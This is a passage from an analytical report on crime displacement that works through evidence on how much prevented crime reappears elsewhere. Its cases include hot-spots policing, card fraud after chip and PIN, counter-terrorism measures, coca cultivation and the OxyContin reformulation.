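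Farrell makes a similar argument, pointing out that the Dutch study measured displacement when many older cars were still on the road, whereas about 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser twenty years after the device appeared. He also credits immobilisers with the whole long-run fall in car theft, in the Netherlands and elsewhere. This claim is harder to accept, because Dutch car theft fell by 85% between 1995 and 2008, far more than the study attributes to the device, and other causes may have contributed. In Australia, for example, burglary and other theft also fell in the early 2000s, when the number of heroin users dropped sharply.

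Governments can close off attackers' alternatives faster by covering old targets as well as new ones. From 1999, Western Australia required immobilisers in new cars and in any car less than 25 years old that changed hands. Morgan and colleagues report that vehicle thefts there had fallen by 64% from their peak by 2009, while thefts in Australia as a whole took until 2013 to fall by 62%. By 2008, thieves nationally were still stealing mostly older cars, most often those aged 15 to 19 years, whereas in Western Australia they stole more cars under five years old than cars of any other age group. The comparison is imperfect because thefts in the state may have started to fall as early as 1995. Thefts there also rose by about 15% between 2008 and 2013, despite the wider coverage.

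Protecting the most attractive targets deters more crime than protecting the same number chosen at random. Cook and MacDonald argue that if banks, jewellers and other lucrative targets are well guarded, crime pays less in general and fewer people take it up. A thief who finds a jeweller's case locked may turn to the costume jewellery on the open rack, but would gain much less and may not bother.

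### Blocking attackers or removing them

A steering lock leaves the thief free to try the next car, but LoJack, a tracking device, often led to an arrest. According to NBER, the arrest rate for stolen cars with a tracker was three times the rate for those without one. In Los Angeles, the device also helped break up 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars. These arrests and closures protect cars without trackers too, because they leave fewer thieves free to steal and fewer workshops buying stolen cars.

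This complicates the test of hidden protection, because some of the fall in American car theft may have come from these arrests and closures rather than from thieves' uncertainty about which cars had trackers. An analyst should therefore not expect a hidden device to protect everyone if nobody follows up its signals.

Closing one workshop doesn't end the demand for stolen doors and gearboxes, so others may take its place and undo some of the gain. The remaining offenders may also switch to other types of crime. In Mexico, theft convictions rose by about 10% in the states with LoJack. Gonzalez-Navarro could not tell whether the courts were convicting more car thieves or car thieves had moved to other kinds of theft. With only 28 observations, the rise could also be due to chance.

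### A checklist

The table restates the conditions as questions about a proposed defence. Each answer suggests whether a static estimate is too high, about right or too low.

| Question | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do attackers want? | A result that they can also get elsewhere | A result that they can get only here | An easy opportunity, or nothing |
| What is their next-best option? | Just as easy and as harmful | Possible, but much less harmful | Not worth the trouble |
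| Can they tell which targets have the defence? | Yes, or they can guess | They do not know that it exists | No, but they know that some targets have it |
| How many targets have it? | A few, visibly | Nearly all | A few, hidden among the rest |
| What happens to attackers who fail? | They are free to try elsewhere | They keep trying here | The police catch them, and few others take their place |

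The answers do not all matter equally. The analyst should consider the next-best option first, because even a determined attacker cannot move without one. An answer in the last column also matters less if the defence is strong and protects only its own target. If the answers conflict, the analyst should put rough values into the formula and check whether sqH exceeds (s + d)p₁C.

In the fenced fuel depot example, an arsonist who wants to burn fuel can see the fence, and can also see that the depot across the river has none. That depot is easier to attack and just as harmful to lose, and the fence doesn't catch attackers, so every answer falls in the "too high" column. If the arsonist is a former employee with a grudge against the owner, the other depot is no substitute. He may keep trying to get past the fence, in which case the static estimate is about right.

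Suppose a company hides trackers in one in twenty of the diggers it hires out. It announces this in the local press without saying which machines have them, and the police follow the signals to the buyers. A gang that steals 30 diggers a year has a 79% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. The gang cannot avoid this risk by choosing a different digger from the same company, and an arrest would also protect other companies' machines. An estimate that counts only the recovered diggers is therefore likely to be too low. If the company put a sticker on each machine with a tracker, the estimate could instead be too high, because the gang could take machines without stickers.

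## Shares measured for street crime and card fraud

Criminologists have looked for displacement in more than a hundred evaluations, mostly of measures against street crime, where there are many offenders and they often take whatever opportunity they find. Most of these evaluations report whether some crime moved but not how much, so few of the results can be used directly in a risk model. Fraud on British payment cards seems to have moved on a larger scale, but the growth of online shopping makes it hard to tell how much.

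### The weighted displacement quotient

The Lancashire example above used the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced for projects that lack long runs of data. In symbols, with A for the target area, B for the buffer around it and C for the control area, and with 0 for before the project and 1 for after, it is:

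quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose that crimes fall from 200 to 120 in the target area, rise from 300 to 320 in the buffer, and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The numerator is 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, so the quotient is −0.25. The 20 extra crimes in the buffer offset a quarter of the 80-crime reduction in the target area (m = 0.25), leaving a net reduction of 60 crimes.

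A quotient below −1 means the rise in the buffer outweighs the fall in the target area, and one above 1 means the buffer improved more than the target area. These readings hold only if the project worked, because if crime in the target area rose relative to the control area, the denominator changes sign and the quotient has no useful interpretation.

The choice of control area can affect the estimate more than anything that happens in the buffer. If crime in the control area had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the evaluator would have expected 180 crimes in the target area and 270 in the buffer without the project. From the same observed counts, the evaluator would then estimate that 60 crimes were prevented and 50 displaced, so m would be 0.83. If crime in the control area had risen to about 1,067, the increase in the buffer would have matched the trend, and m would be zero.

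Chance adds a further error. If crimes occur independently of one another, a count of about 300 typically varies by about 17 from one period to the next, so a rise of 20 could easily be due to chance. Even if the control trend were known exactly, a 95% interval for m in this example would run from about −0.4 to 0.9. A modeller who takes m from a single small project should include an interval of that width in the model.

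It helps to recalculate the quotient for several buffers and periods, as Cahill did for rebuilt public housing. Cahill used one ring extending 1,000 feet from each site and another beyond it. At two sites in Washington, D.C., every version showed a diffusion of benefits, but in Milwaukee some showed displacement.

### What the reviews count

The most cited review, published by Guerette and Bowers in 2009, covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many evaluations included checks for more than one kind of displacement, so the review contains 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

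The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that reappeared, so it should not be entered in a model as m. Suppose that four projects each prevent 100 crimes locally and that displacement appears at one of them. The value of m for the four projects together is 0.025 if 10 crimes reappear there, 0.225 if 90 do, and 0.375 if 150 do. In all three cases, an evaluator would find displacement in a quarter of the projects.

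The coding makes the percentage even harder to interpret. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A small chance rise in crime could meet that standard, and reviewers could miss real displacement in a study with few crimes. Only 13 of the evaluations had the data to calculate the size of displacement. In those, displacement was on average smaller than the local gain, so m was below 1.

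The even balance between displacement and diffusion also hides a difference between kinds of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives this breakdown, which accounts for 572 of the checks:

| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
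| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in checks for spatial effects. In the other 300 checks combined, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Evaluators may have looked for a change of method or target mainly where they already suspected one, which would inflate the 28%. Even so, the common summary that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement rests on the results for neighbouring streets.

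### Hot-spots policing

Hot-spots policing concentrates officers on the few street corners, blocks or buildings where crime is most frequent. It is the subject of the largest body of controlled studies in this field. In 2019, Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 of these studies, containing 78 tests, and concluded that crime fell at the treated places and often in the surrounding streets too.

Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, recalculated the size of the local effect from 60 of these tests. The 2019 review had used Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. By that method, crime fell by about 8% on average. But the value of Cohen's d for crime counts depends on how an evaluator divides the counts by area and time, so results from a single building and from a police district are not comparable. The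 newer calculation divides the change in crime at treated places by the change at control places, and gives an average fall of 16%.

That 16% is a local effect, so a model should multiply it by 1 − m. Judging by the reviews, m for nearby displacement is around zero or slightly negative. The individual studies are too small to show much more. If a hot spot has 100 crimes a year, patrols prevent 16 of them, and the surrounding streets have 500, a 3.2% rise in those streets would cancel the whole gain. But a count of 500 commonly varies by more than 4% by chance. Pooling many studies reduces this random variation but doesn't correct an error they all share.

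One such error can arise when the control places are close enough to receive displaced crime. If a treated street and a control street each had 100 crimes, and ten move from the first to the second, the counts become 90 and 110. Comparing the two streets gives an 18% fall, although crime on the treated street fell by only 10% and total crime did not change. The estimate therefore overstates the local effect and also misses the displacement.

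### Jersey City

*Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (1995) used a hot-spots experiment in Minneapolis to argue that ordinary evaluations are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues therefore made displacement the main subject of an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, reported in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010).

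The researchers chose two sites where any shift of crime to nearby blocks should have been easy to see. One had street drug dealing and much violence, and the other had street prostitution. The researchers expected offenders at both to need the income. No physical barrier enclosed either site, and the surrounding blocks had some crime but not so much that a rise would be hard to spot. At the drug site, a squad of nine took over an area that two officers had covered. At the other, the police arrested prostitutes and clients, fenced off a wooded area and worked with groups that offered drug treatment. Officers had instructions not to add policing in two surrounding rings of blocks. Trained observers watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, in more than 6,000 sessions before, during and after the crackdown.

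Prostitution at the target site fell by almost 70% in the first month. In the surrounding rings, it fell by 38% to 64% after adjustment for the citywide trend, depending on the ring and period. Observed drug activity fell by 55% at the target site in the first month, and by 33% to 80% in the rings after adjustment. The falls in the rings were not statistically significant at the usual level because there was so little drug activity there. The study had no comparison sites, so it used emergency calls from the rest of the city to make the adjustment.

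Interviews with arrested people provide one of the few direct estimates of the substitution share. Three prostitutes (9.7%) and six people arrested at the drug site (11.8%) reported moving elsewhere. Others said they felt safe where people knew them, or that selling drugs on someone else's territory could get them killed. If those who moved were as active as before, about 14% of the first month's fall in prostitution and 21% of the fall in drug activity would have reappeared elsewhere. Activity in the rings still fell, perhaps because some people who had offended there were in jail, had given up or did not know where the crackdown ended.

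However, a substitution share of 0.1 is probably too low. The researchers interviewed people arrested in the target areas, so anyone who left early and stayed away was less likely to be sampled. Changes of method were also fairly common. Some prostitutes stayed in the area but began arranging meetings with clients in advance, which kept them off the street and out of the observers' counts. This is an improvement in public disorder, but it counts toward s if the analyst wants to know how much prostitution took place.

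Weisburd and colleagues also chose a third site, to study burglary, but dropped it because the police did not carry out the measures consistently. We can therefore learn little from their results about theft, for which the largest experiment suggests the opposite of what they found.

### Bogotá

In 2016, the city of Bogotá reassigned police and cleaning crews to streets with crime problems. Blattman, Green and colleagues helped design the programme as an experiment, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019). It covered 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. A lottery assigned 756 of them to extra patrols for eight months, which raised police time from 92 to 169 minutes a day. It assigned 201 to better lighting, cleaning and similar services, and 75 of these received both treatments. To measure displacement, the researchers compared control streets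 within 250 metres of a treated street with those further away. They also followed nearly 78,000 nearby streets that were not in the lottery.

Their best estimate was that the programme prevented about 100 reported crimes on treated streets, while total reported crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. Property crime rose by 990 and violent crime fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither of these changes was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants the money and tries another street, whereas a fight that police prevent may not happen at another time or place.

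Taken literally, 100 crimes prevented and 900 displaced would make m equal to 9, but that figure is useless in a model because the fall on treated streets could easily have been zero. The citywide range is more informative. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), concludes that the programme did not reduce total crime by more than 2%. For a similar redeployment of police, a cautious model could therefore set the net effect on total crime to zero, with a 2% reduction as the upper limit. It should treat theft and violence separately, with a higher m for theft.

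The result does not establish that crime moved, and some diffusion of benefits is still possible, because 2% of reported crime is about 800 offences, far more than the estimated fall on the treated streets. *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* reports different results from a similar experiment in Medellín, Colombia, where it found no displacement. Car thefts also fell in nearby hot spots, and by about 11% across the city, although the patrols had no direct effect on other crimes. If theft tends to move because thieves keep their motive, it is unclear why car theft in Medellín did not.

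### Crimes that move out of sight

Sceptics object that most studies would miss crime that moved to another district or changed its form. The 2009 review supports them, since almost half its checks were for displacement to another place and only 5% were for displacement to another time. Blattman and colleagues add that the typical hot-spots study has fewer than 30 treated places. They also note that some studies measure displacement only within one or two blocks, and some only after the extra policing has ended.

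Defenders of the consensus reply that displacement should be greatest on nearby streets. Offenders usually know the area around their home and regular haunts, and searching further away takes effort and involves unfamiliar risks. The Jersey City interviews support this for drug dealers and prostitutes. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* (2014) reviewed 43 studies of areas bigger than hot spots and again found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. However, none of the studies was a randomised experiment, and displaced crime is harder to tell from ordinary variation in a larger area.

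The reply is fairly convincing for impulsive offenders with local habits. It is weaker for offenders with a fixed aim. Mexican car thieves, for example, turned to neighbouring states for the same models, and Blattman and colleagues recount that drunk drivers in an Indian experiment drove around police checkpoints. For such offenders, an m measured in the next street is better treated as a lower limit. Neither side has much evidence on changes in the type of crime. Measuring these would require counting every type an offender might turn to.

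### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Banks come closer to such a count, because they record fraud on British cards by type, including fraud committed abroad. With chip and PIN, a shopper types a four-digit code instead of signing, and a chip replaces the magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy. The system started on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. APACS was the British payments industry's association.

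The table shows losses in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2008 are from APACS, as printed by the trade magazine Electronic Payments International, and the later ones are from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Remote purchases are those made online, by phone or by post, where nobody can check the chip.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
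|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Card stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 618.1 | 594.9 |

Losses on lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2008, while total losses rose by a fifth. In 2005, APACS said that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters to move online (Pinsent Masons, *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK*). In 2007, APACS asked for remote-purchase fraud to be seen in the context of the huge growth in online and phone shopping (Finextra, *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*). Both explanations can be partly right, and the size of m depends on how much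 weight each deserves.

APACS put fraud in face-to-face transactions on British high streets at £218.8 million in 2004 and £73 million in 2007, a local fall of £145.8 million. Over the same period, remote-purchase fraud rose by £139.7 million, to £290.5 million. If it would otherwise have stayed level, nearly the whole gain reappeared. But it was already growing. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* gives losses of £122.1 million for 2003, so the rise in 2004 alone was 23.5%. APACS's statement that these losses rose by 122% between 2001 and 2006 implies growth of about 13% a year from 2001 to 2003. Each assumption produces a different m:

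| Growth without chip and PIN | Expected remote-purchase fraud in 2007 (£m) | Excess (£m) | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151 | 140 | 0.96 |
| 13% a year | 218 | 73 | 0.50 |
| 23.5% a year | 284 | 6 | 0.04 |

The first row is hard to defend, because online shopping was growing quickly. The last row may overcorrect for that growth, because banks were already sending out chip cards in 2004 and some fraudsters may have moved early. The middle row uses growth from before most of the roll-out and is a reasonable central value, but a model should allow for almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

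Two other errors make the table's values of m too low. The table leaves out fraud that moved abroad, where criminals could use copies of British cards in countries without chip readers. Fraud abroad made up 39% of all card losses by 2007, and including the part that chip and PIN displaced would raise m. The roll-out also inflated the starting point from which the local fall is measured. Thefts of cards from the post rose by 62% in 2004, probably because banks were posting so many new ones. Leaving out that temporary rise of about £28 million would reduce the local fall and raise each m by up to a quarter.

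On the other hand, face-to-face fraud might have kept growing without chip and PIN, in which case the local effect was larger and m smaller. APACS had forecast that total losses would exceed £800 million by 2005 without the new system, whereas actual losses were £439.4 million. The forecast deserves little weight as a baseline because it came from the industry that was introducing the system, and because losses in 2004, before the system had formally started, were only £504.8 million.

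Dividing losses by spending also allows for growth. Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls* puts card fraud at 14.1p per £100 spent in 2004 and 9.5p in 2006. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports a rise to about 12p in 2008. The figure had fallen to 5.7p by 2025. Card users are clearly safer per pound spent than in 2004, but the ratio cannot show how much fraud moved, because it divides by all card spending, and remote purchases became a larger part of that spending.

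Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £169.8 million in 2008 to £4.7 million in 2025, a drop that UK Finance attributes to the spread of chip technology to other countries. An evaluation that stopped in 2008 would have counted the displacement of fraud abroad as permanent. Fraudsters could still make remote purchases, which accounted for 71% of card fraud losses in 2025.

Banks have since added one-time passcodes to many online payments, and fraudsters have responded by tricking people into revealing the codes. The average loss per remote-purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to the passcodes. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed. A model that used the lower loss per case but kept the number of cases fixed would have predicted a 56% fall in total losses. Online shopping was still growing,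 so not all the extra cases are a response to the passcodes.

Even the card figures leave out some of the crimes that card fraudsters could switch to. Authorised fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending money, need not involve a card. It cost £576.4 million in 2025, almost as much as all card fraud. UK Finance has comparable figures only from 2020, and they do not show whether these criminals once used stolen cards.

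The mix of scams within authorised fraud has also changed. Scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, fell from more than half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Scams in which the victim intends to pay the fraudster, such as fake investments, grew to £437 million. Payee-name checks and warning messages can help against the first kind but do little against the second, so substitution is a plausible explanation. But victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake, and some of the losses recorded in 2025 come from scams that began much earlier.

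## Shares measured for terrorism, piracy and drugs

Terrorists, pirates and drug traffickers should be more likely to substitute than the average thief. They usually keep the same goal after losing one method or route, and they often have an organisation that can look for another. But researchers have measured these shifts less often than displacement of street crime, and many of the studies give only the direction of a shift, not its size. The most detailed figures are for users of the painkiller OxyContin, who are not attackers.

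### Hijackings after airport screening

American airports began screening all passengers in 1973. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, fitted a model to hijackings through 1972 and used it to forecast how many there would have been from 1973 to 1976 without screening. There were 11 hijackings in those years, and the model predicted 41 to 67 more than that, so the estimated local effect is a fall of 79% to 86%. The forecast assumes that a hijacker's risk of capture would have stayed at its 1972 level.

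Hijackings outside the United States also fell, which makes it unlikely that many hijackers shifted to foreign airlines. Landes counts 174 from 1968 to 1972 and 56 in the years after that, or roughly 35 a year before and 14 a year after. Other countries were installing metal detectors too, so this fall can't be attributed to American screening.

A later study, *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, also found fewer new attempts when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Successful hijackings tended to set off further ones, so preventing one probably prevented some later attempts too. A static estimate leaves out this benefit. However, the measures reduced only hijackings without a terrorist motive. Much of the drop in hijackings may therefore have come from deterring people who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba and had little reason to turn to assassination instead.

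In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the earlier numbers of every type. For each policy, they added a variable that switches on when the policy begins. With this method, a fall in hijackings and a rise in kidnappings can both appear as effects of the same policy.

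Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings. They also reduced incidents involving diplomats, which is a diffusion of benefits from one method of attack to another. But assassinations and kidnappings increased, as did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

These results count incidents, so they can't be used to calculate a reappearance share for deaths. Suppose that screening prevents 20 hijackings that would have killed 8 people, and that the same groups instead carry out 8 assassinations, which kill 10. The share m is then 0.4 for incidents, which makes the policy look like a clear success, but it is 1.25 for deaths, which means the policy has done net harm. According to NSF, the American government's science funding agency, the economist Todd Sandler concluded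 that something similar may have happened when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people, with fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

### Deaths per attack

Attacks on the defended target can also become deadlier. University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes research by Henda Hsu and David McDowall, who used 31 years of data to examine both this possibility and the more familiar one that harm moves elsewhere. The formula for the retention ratio leaves out any increase in deadliness, because it uses the same harm, C, for every successful attack on the defended target before and after the defence. In the running example, the attackers who stay cause 5 units of harm. If each of their successes did twice as much damage as before, they would cause 10, and the net effect would fall from 29 to 24.

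A switch to suicide attacks could have this effect. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which uses data on terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2016, found that militants use suicide attacks more often against hard targets, and that these attacks succeed more often there. This is only indirect evidence about defences, because it compares different targets rather than the same target before and after it gained protection. Armies, for example, may attract suicide attacks for reasons unrelated to their defences.

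Jihadists in Europe seem to have responded differently. *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* found that they almost entirely avoided well-protected targets and increasingly chose soft ones. They also considered more ambitious targets early in their planning than later. Some of this substitution therefore happens before an attack, so a count of attacks at the protected site would not show it. Many wanted mass casualties, but few of their attacks caused them.

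Findings on whether the security measures adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 displaced terrorism can depend on what researchers count. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether better protection inside the United States had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found no support for this. A later study by the same researchers found that attacks on American targets abroad had become deadlier. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports an 18% increase in the proportion of these attacks that were fatal, even excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. Attacks on other countries' targets showed no significant change.

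The two findings are compatible. If 18% is a relative increase, a fall of about 15% in total attacks would leave the number of fatal attacks unchanged, and a larger fall would reduce it. The proportion of attacks that are fatal could also rise without any group becoming more dangerous, if amateurs gave up and capable groups carried on. It is also unclear whether better security caused the rise. Leaving out the two war zones doesn't remove any effect the wars had on attackers in other countries.

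Evidence of this quality is typical of the field. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, of which only seven contained moderately rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism programme. Summarising their review, Public Safety Canada lists metal detectors as effective against hijacking but notes that they may have increased other attacks, and that some other measures may have increased terrorism. The lack of a published m for a counter-terrorism measure is therefore not evidence that m is small.

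### Pirates, coca growers and traffickers

From 2009, foreign navies concentrated on protecting a shipping corridor through the Gulf of Aden. Attacks there soon declined, but Somali pirates began using captured vessels as floating bases and struck far out in the Indian Ocean. Total attacks stayed above 200 a year until 2011, then fell to about 15 in 2013. By then many merchant ships carried armed guards, who protected them wherever they sailed. An evaluator with data only to 2011 would have concluded that the patrols had mostly moved the attacks. With data to 2013, the evaluator might have credited the patrols with a fall that was due in large part to the guards. Neither evaluation would give a reliable estimate of m, because piracy was already growing when the patrols began and several countermeasures overlapped.

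Growing of coca, the plant from which cocaine is made, has moved between countries. In the second half of the 1990s, the area under coca fell by more than half in Peru and Bolivia. Bolivia was uprooting the crop, and Peru's air force was shooting down planes that carried semi-processed coca to Colombia. Meanwhile, the area in Colombia roughly tripled, and the total for the three countries hardly changed. If all the growth in Colombia was a response to the losses elsewhere, m was about 1. The true figure was probably lower, since a fungus also damaged Peru's crop and Colombia's armed groups had their own reasons to encourage planting.

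The reverse shift was smaller. Colombia stepped up aerial spraying around 2000, and its coca area fell by about half within a few years, while Peru and Bolivia regained only a small part of the area Colombia lost. Growers also learned to get more cocaine from each hectare, so the fall in area overstates the fall in supply. An m calculated from hectares would miss that change of method, much as an m calculated from terrorist incidents misses a change in deaths per attack.

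In Mexico, crackdowns on trafficking seem to have increased violence both where they took place and elsewhere. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, compared municipalities where the PAN, the conservative party that led the campaign against traffickers, narrowly won the mayoral election with those where it narrowly lost. These municipalities should be similar on average, so later differences between them are probably due to who won. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow PAN victories. Dell's evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened the gangs in control and that rivals then fought for their territory.

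To trace the drugs, Dell modelled the routes traffickers would choose through the Mexican road network to the American border, and how those routes would change if a PAN victory made a municipality harder to cross. Violence also increased in the municipalities to which the model diverted traffic. These results can't give a reappearance share, because violence rose where the PAN won too. An analyst who measured the flow of drugs instead might find a local fall and a large m, but traffickers keep their shipments secret.

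### OxyContin

OxyContin pills contain a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which they release over 12 hours. Some people crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that turns gummy when crushed and is much harder to snort or inject.

The people who misused OxyContin were consumers who were not trying to defeat a defender, and most of the deaths were their own. Modellers should therefore not assume that attackers would behave exactly as they did. But the calculation is the same, because the company made one method harder while demand remained and a deadlier alternative was available.

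The new pill worked if only OxyContin misuse is counted. Self-reported misuse of the drug fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). In a static estimate, deaths from misuse would fall roughly in proportion.

Alpert and colleagues compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010, because the new pill should have mattered most where misuse was highest. States with high and low misuse had almost the same rate of heroin deaths until 2010, but the rate then rose faster where misuse had been higher. They estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. One percentage point is 1,000 people per 100,000, so this is about one extra heroin death a year for every 320 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. They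 attribute up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. That figure is less certain because it relies on extrapolating to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) searched monthly data for the point when the trend in heroin deaths most probably changed, and found it in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high or low beforehand. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both had been high, as one would expect if painkiller users were moving to a drug that was easy to find nearby.

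Around the same time, Florida was starting to close clinics that sold painkillers freely, including to visitors from other states, but the closures probably explain only a small part of the rise. Alpert and colleagues get much the same estimate when they leave Florida out. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose 3.5-fold by the end of 2014 even in states whose residents made little use of the Florida clinics, compared with 4.5-fold in other states.

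The reappearance share is harder to estimate than the rise in heroin deaths. Evans and colleagues write in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death, which would make m exactly 1, but their results are less definite. After the change, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in three of the four groups of states and, if anything, faster in the fourth. Nationally, they found no statistically clear change in the combined trend. This is consistent with an m of 1 or a somewhat lower value.

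The estimates by Alpert and colleagues don't narrow the range. In their simplest model, each percentage point of earlier misuse is associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 and 1.1 fewer deaths from other opioids, which would make m equal to 2. When they adjust for differences in the states' populations and economies, the figures become 2.8 and 0.3, and m would be about 9. The ratio is of little use because the fall in deaths from other opioids could easily be zero, as could the local fall in the Bogotá policing experiment. The total is more informative, and they found no evidence that overdose deaths as a whole fell in the first three years.

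Overdose deaths could have stayed level even if most people who gave up painkillers did not switch to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. The harm ratio is therefore about 3.3, so the extra heroin deaths would cancel the reduction in painkiller deaths if 30% of those who gave up painkillers took up heroin.

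It is uncertain whether that many did. Evans and colleagues estimate that at most 10% of recreational painkiller users move to heroin in a year, but people who crushed OxyContin were probably more heavily addicted than the average recreational user. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, a third of whom had replaced it with other drugs. Of that third, 70% had switched to heroin, and only 3% reported giving up drugs altogether. People in treatment are also an unusual group. If those who crushed the pills already ran a higher risk than 0.15%, the harm ratio for them was below 3.3.

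The choice of unit matters here as it did for terrorism. Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing painkillers or heroin probably fell, because even at the end of their study painkiller misusers outnumbered heroin users by about ten to one. Much of the gain may have remained if the analyst counts users, but almost none if the analyst counts deaths.

In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) dispute that the users switched to heroin. They used records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014, which a court had released after a legal challenge by *The Washington Post*. Unlike the earlier data, these records separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which remained easy to crush. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for pill strength.

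Zhang and Guth calculate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse. They find no overall effect of the new pill on deaths from opioids or heroin. In their analysis, heroin deaths rose where generic oxycodone use had been high, and the rise was not statistically clear until 2012. When they leave generic oxycodone out, they get the same result as the earlier studies, which suggests that those studies may have attributed the effect of generic oxycodone to OxyContin.

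The 68% is the closest this literature comes to a directly measured reappearance share, although the paper presents it as a back-of-the-envelope figure and it covers sales to patients as well as to misusers. It also helps explain why nobody has found a fall in total deaths. If misuse of OxyContin fell by 40%, OxyContin was a fifth of the oxycodone market, and about a third of the fall was not replaced, the net reduction would be less than 3% of the market. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in death rates that were changing fast for other reasons.

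Both sides agree that the new pill did not measurably reduce total deaths. They disagree about which drug people moved to, and so about the harm ratio, which would be close to 1 for generic oxycodone and well above 1 for heroin. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) partly reconcile the two positions in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*. They found that some OxyContin users moved to a similar painkiller, Opana ER, and that a second wave of users moved to heroin when Opana ER's maker reformulated it 18 months later. This would put the second wave in 2012, when the rise in heroin deaths becomes clear in Zhang and Guth's data. But the second wave doesn't explain why the national trend turned in September 2010, so some users probably went straight from OxyContin to heroin.

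### Comparison with opportunistic crime

The shares for coca and OxyContin are far above those for hot-spots policing, where m for nearby streets is around zero. Some of this gap is due to the choice of cases, since a measure that caused no shift would have attracted less research. Economists took an interest in OxyContin because heroin deaths had quadrupled, and coca became a standard example because cultivation had so visibly moved.

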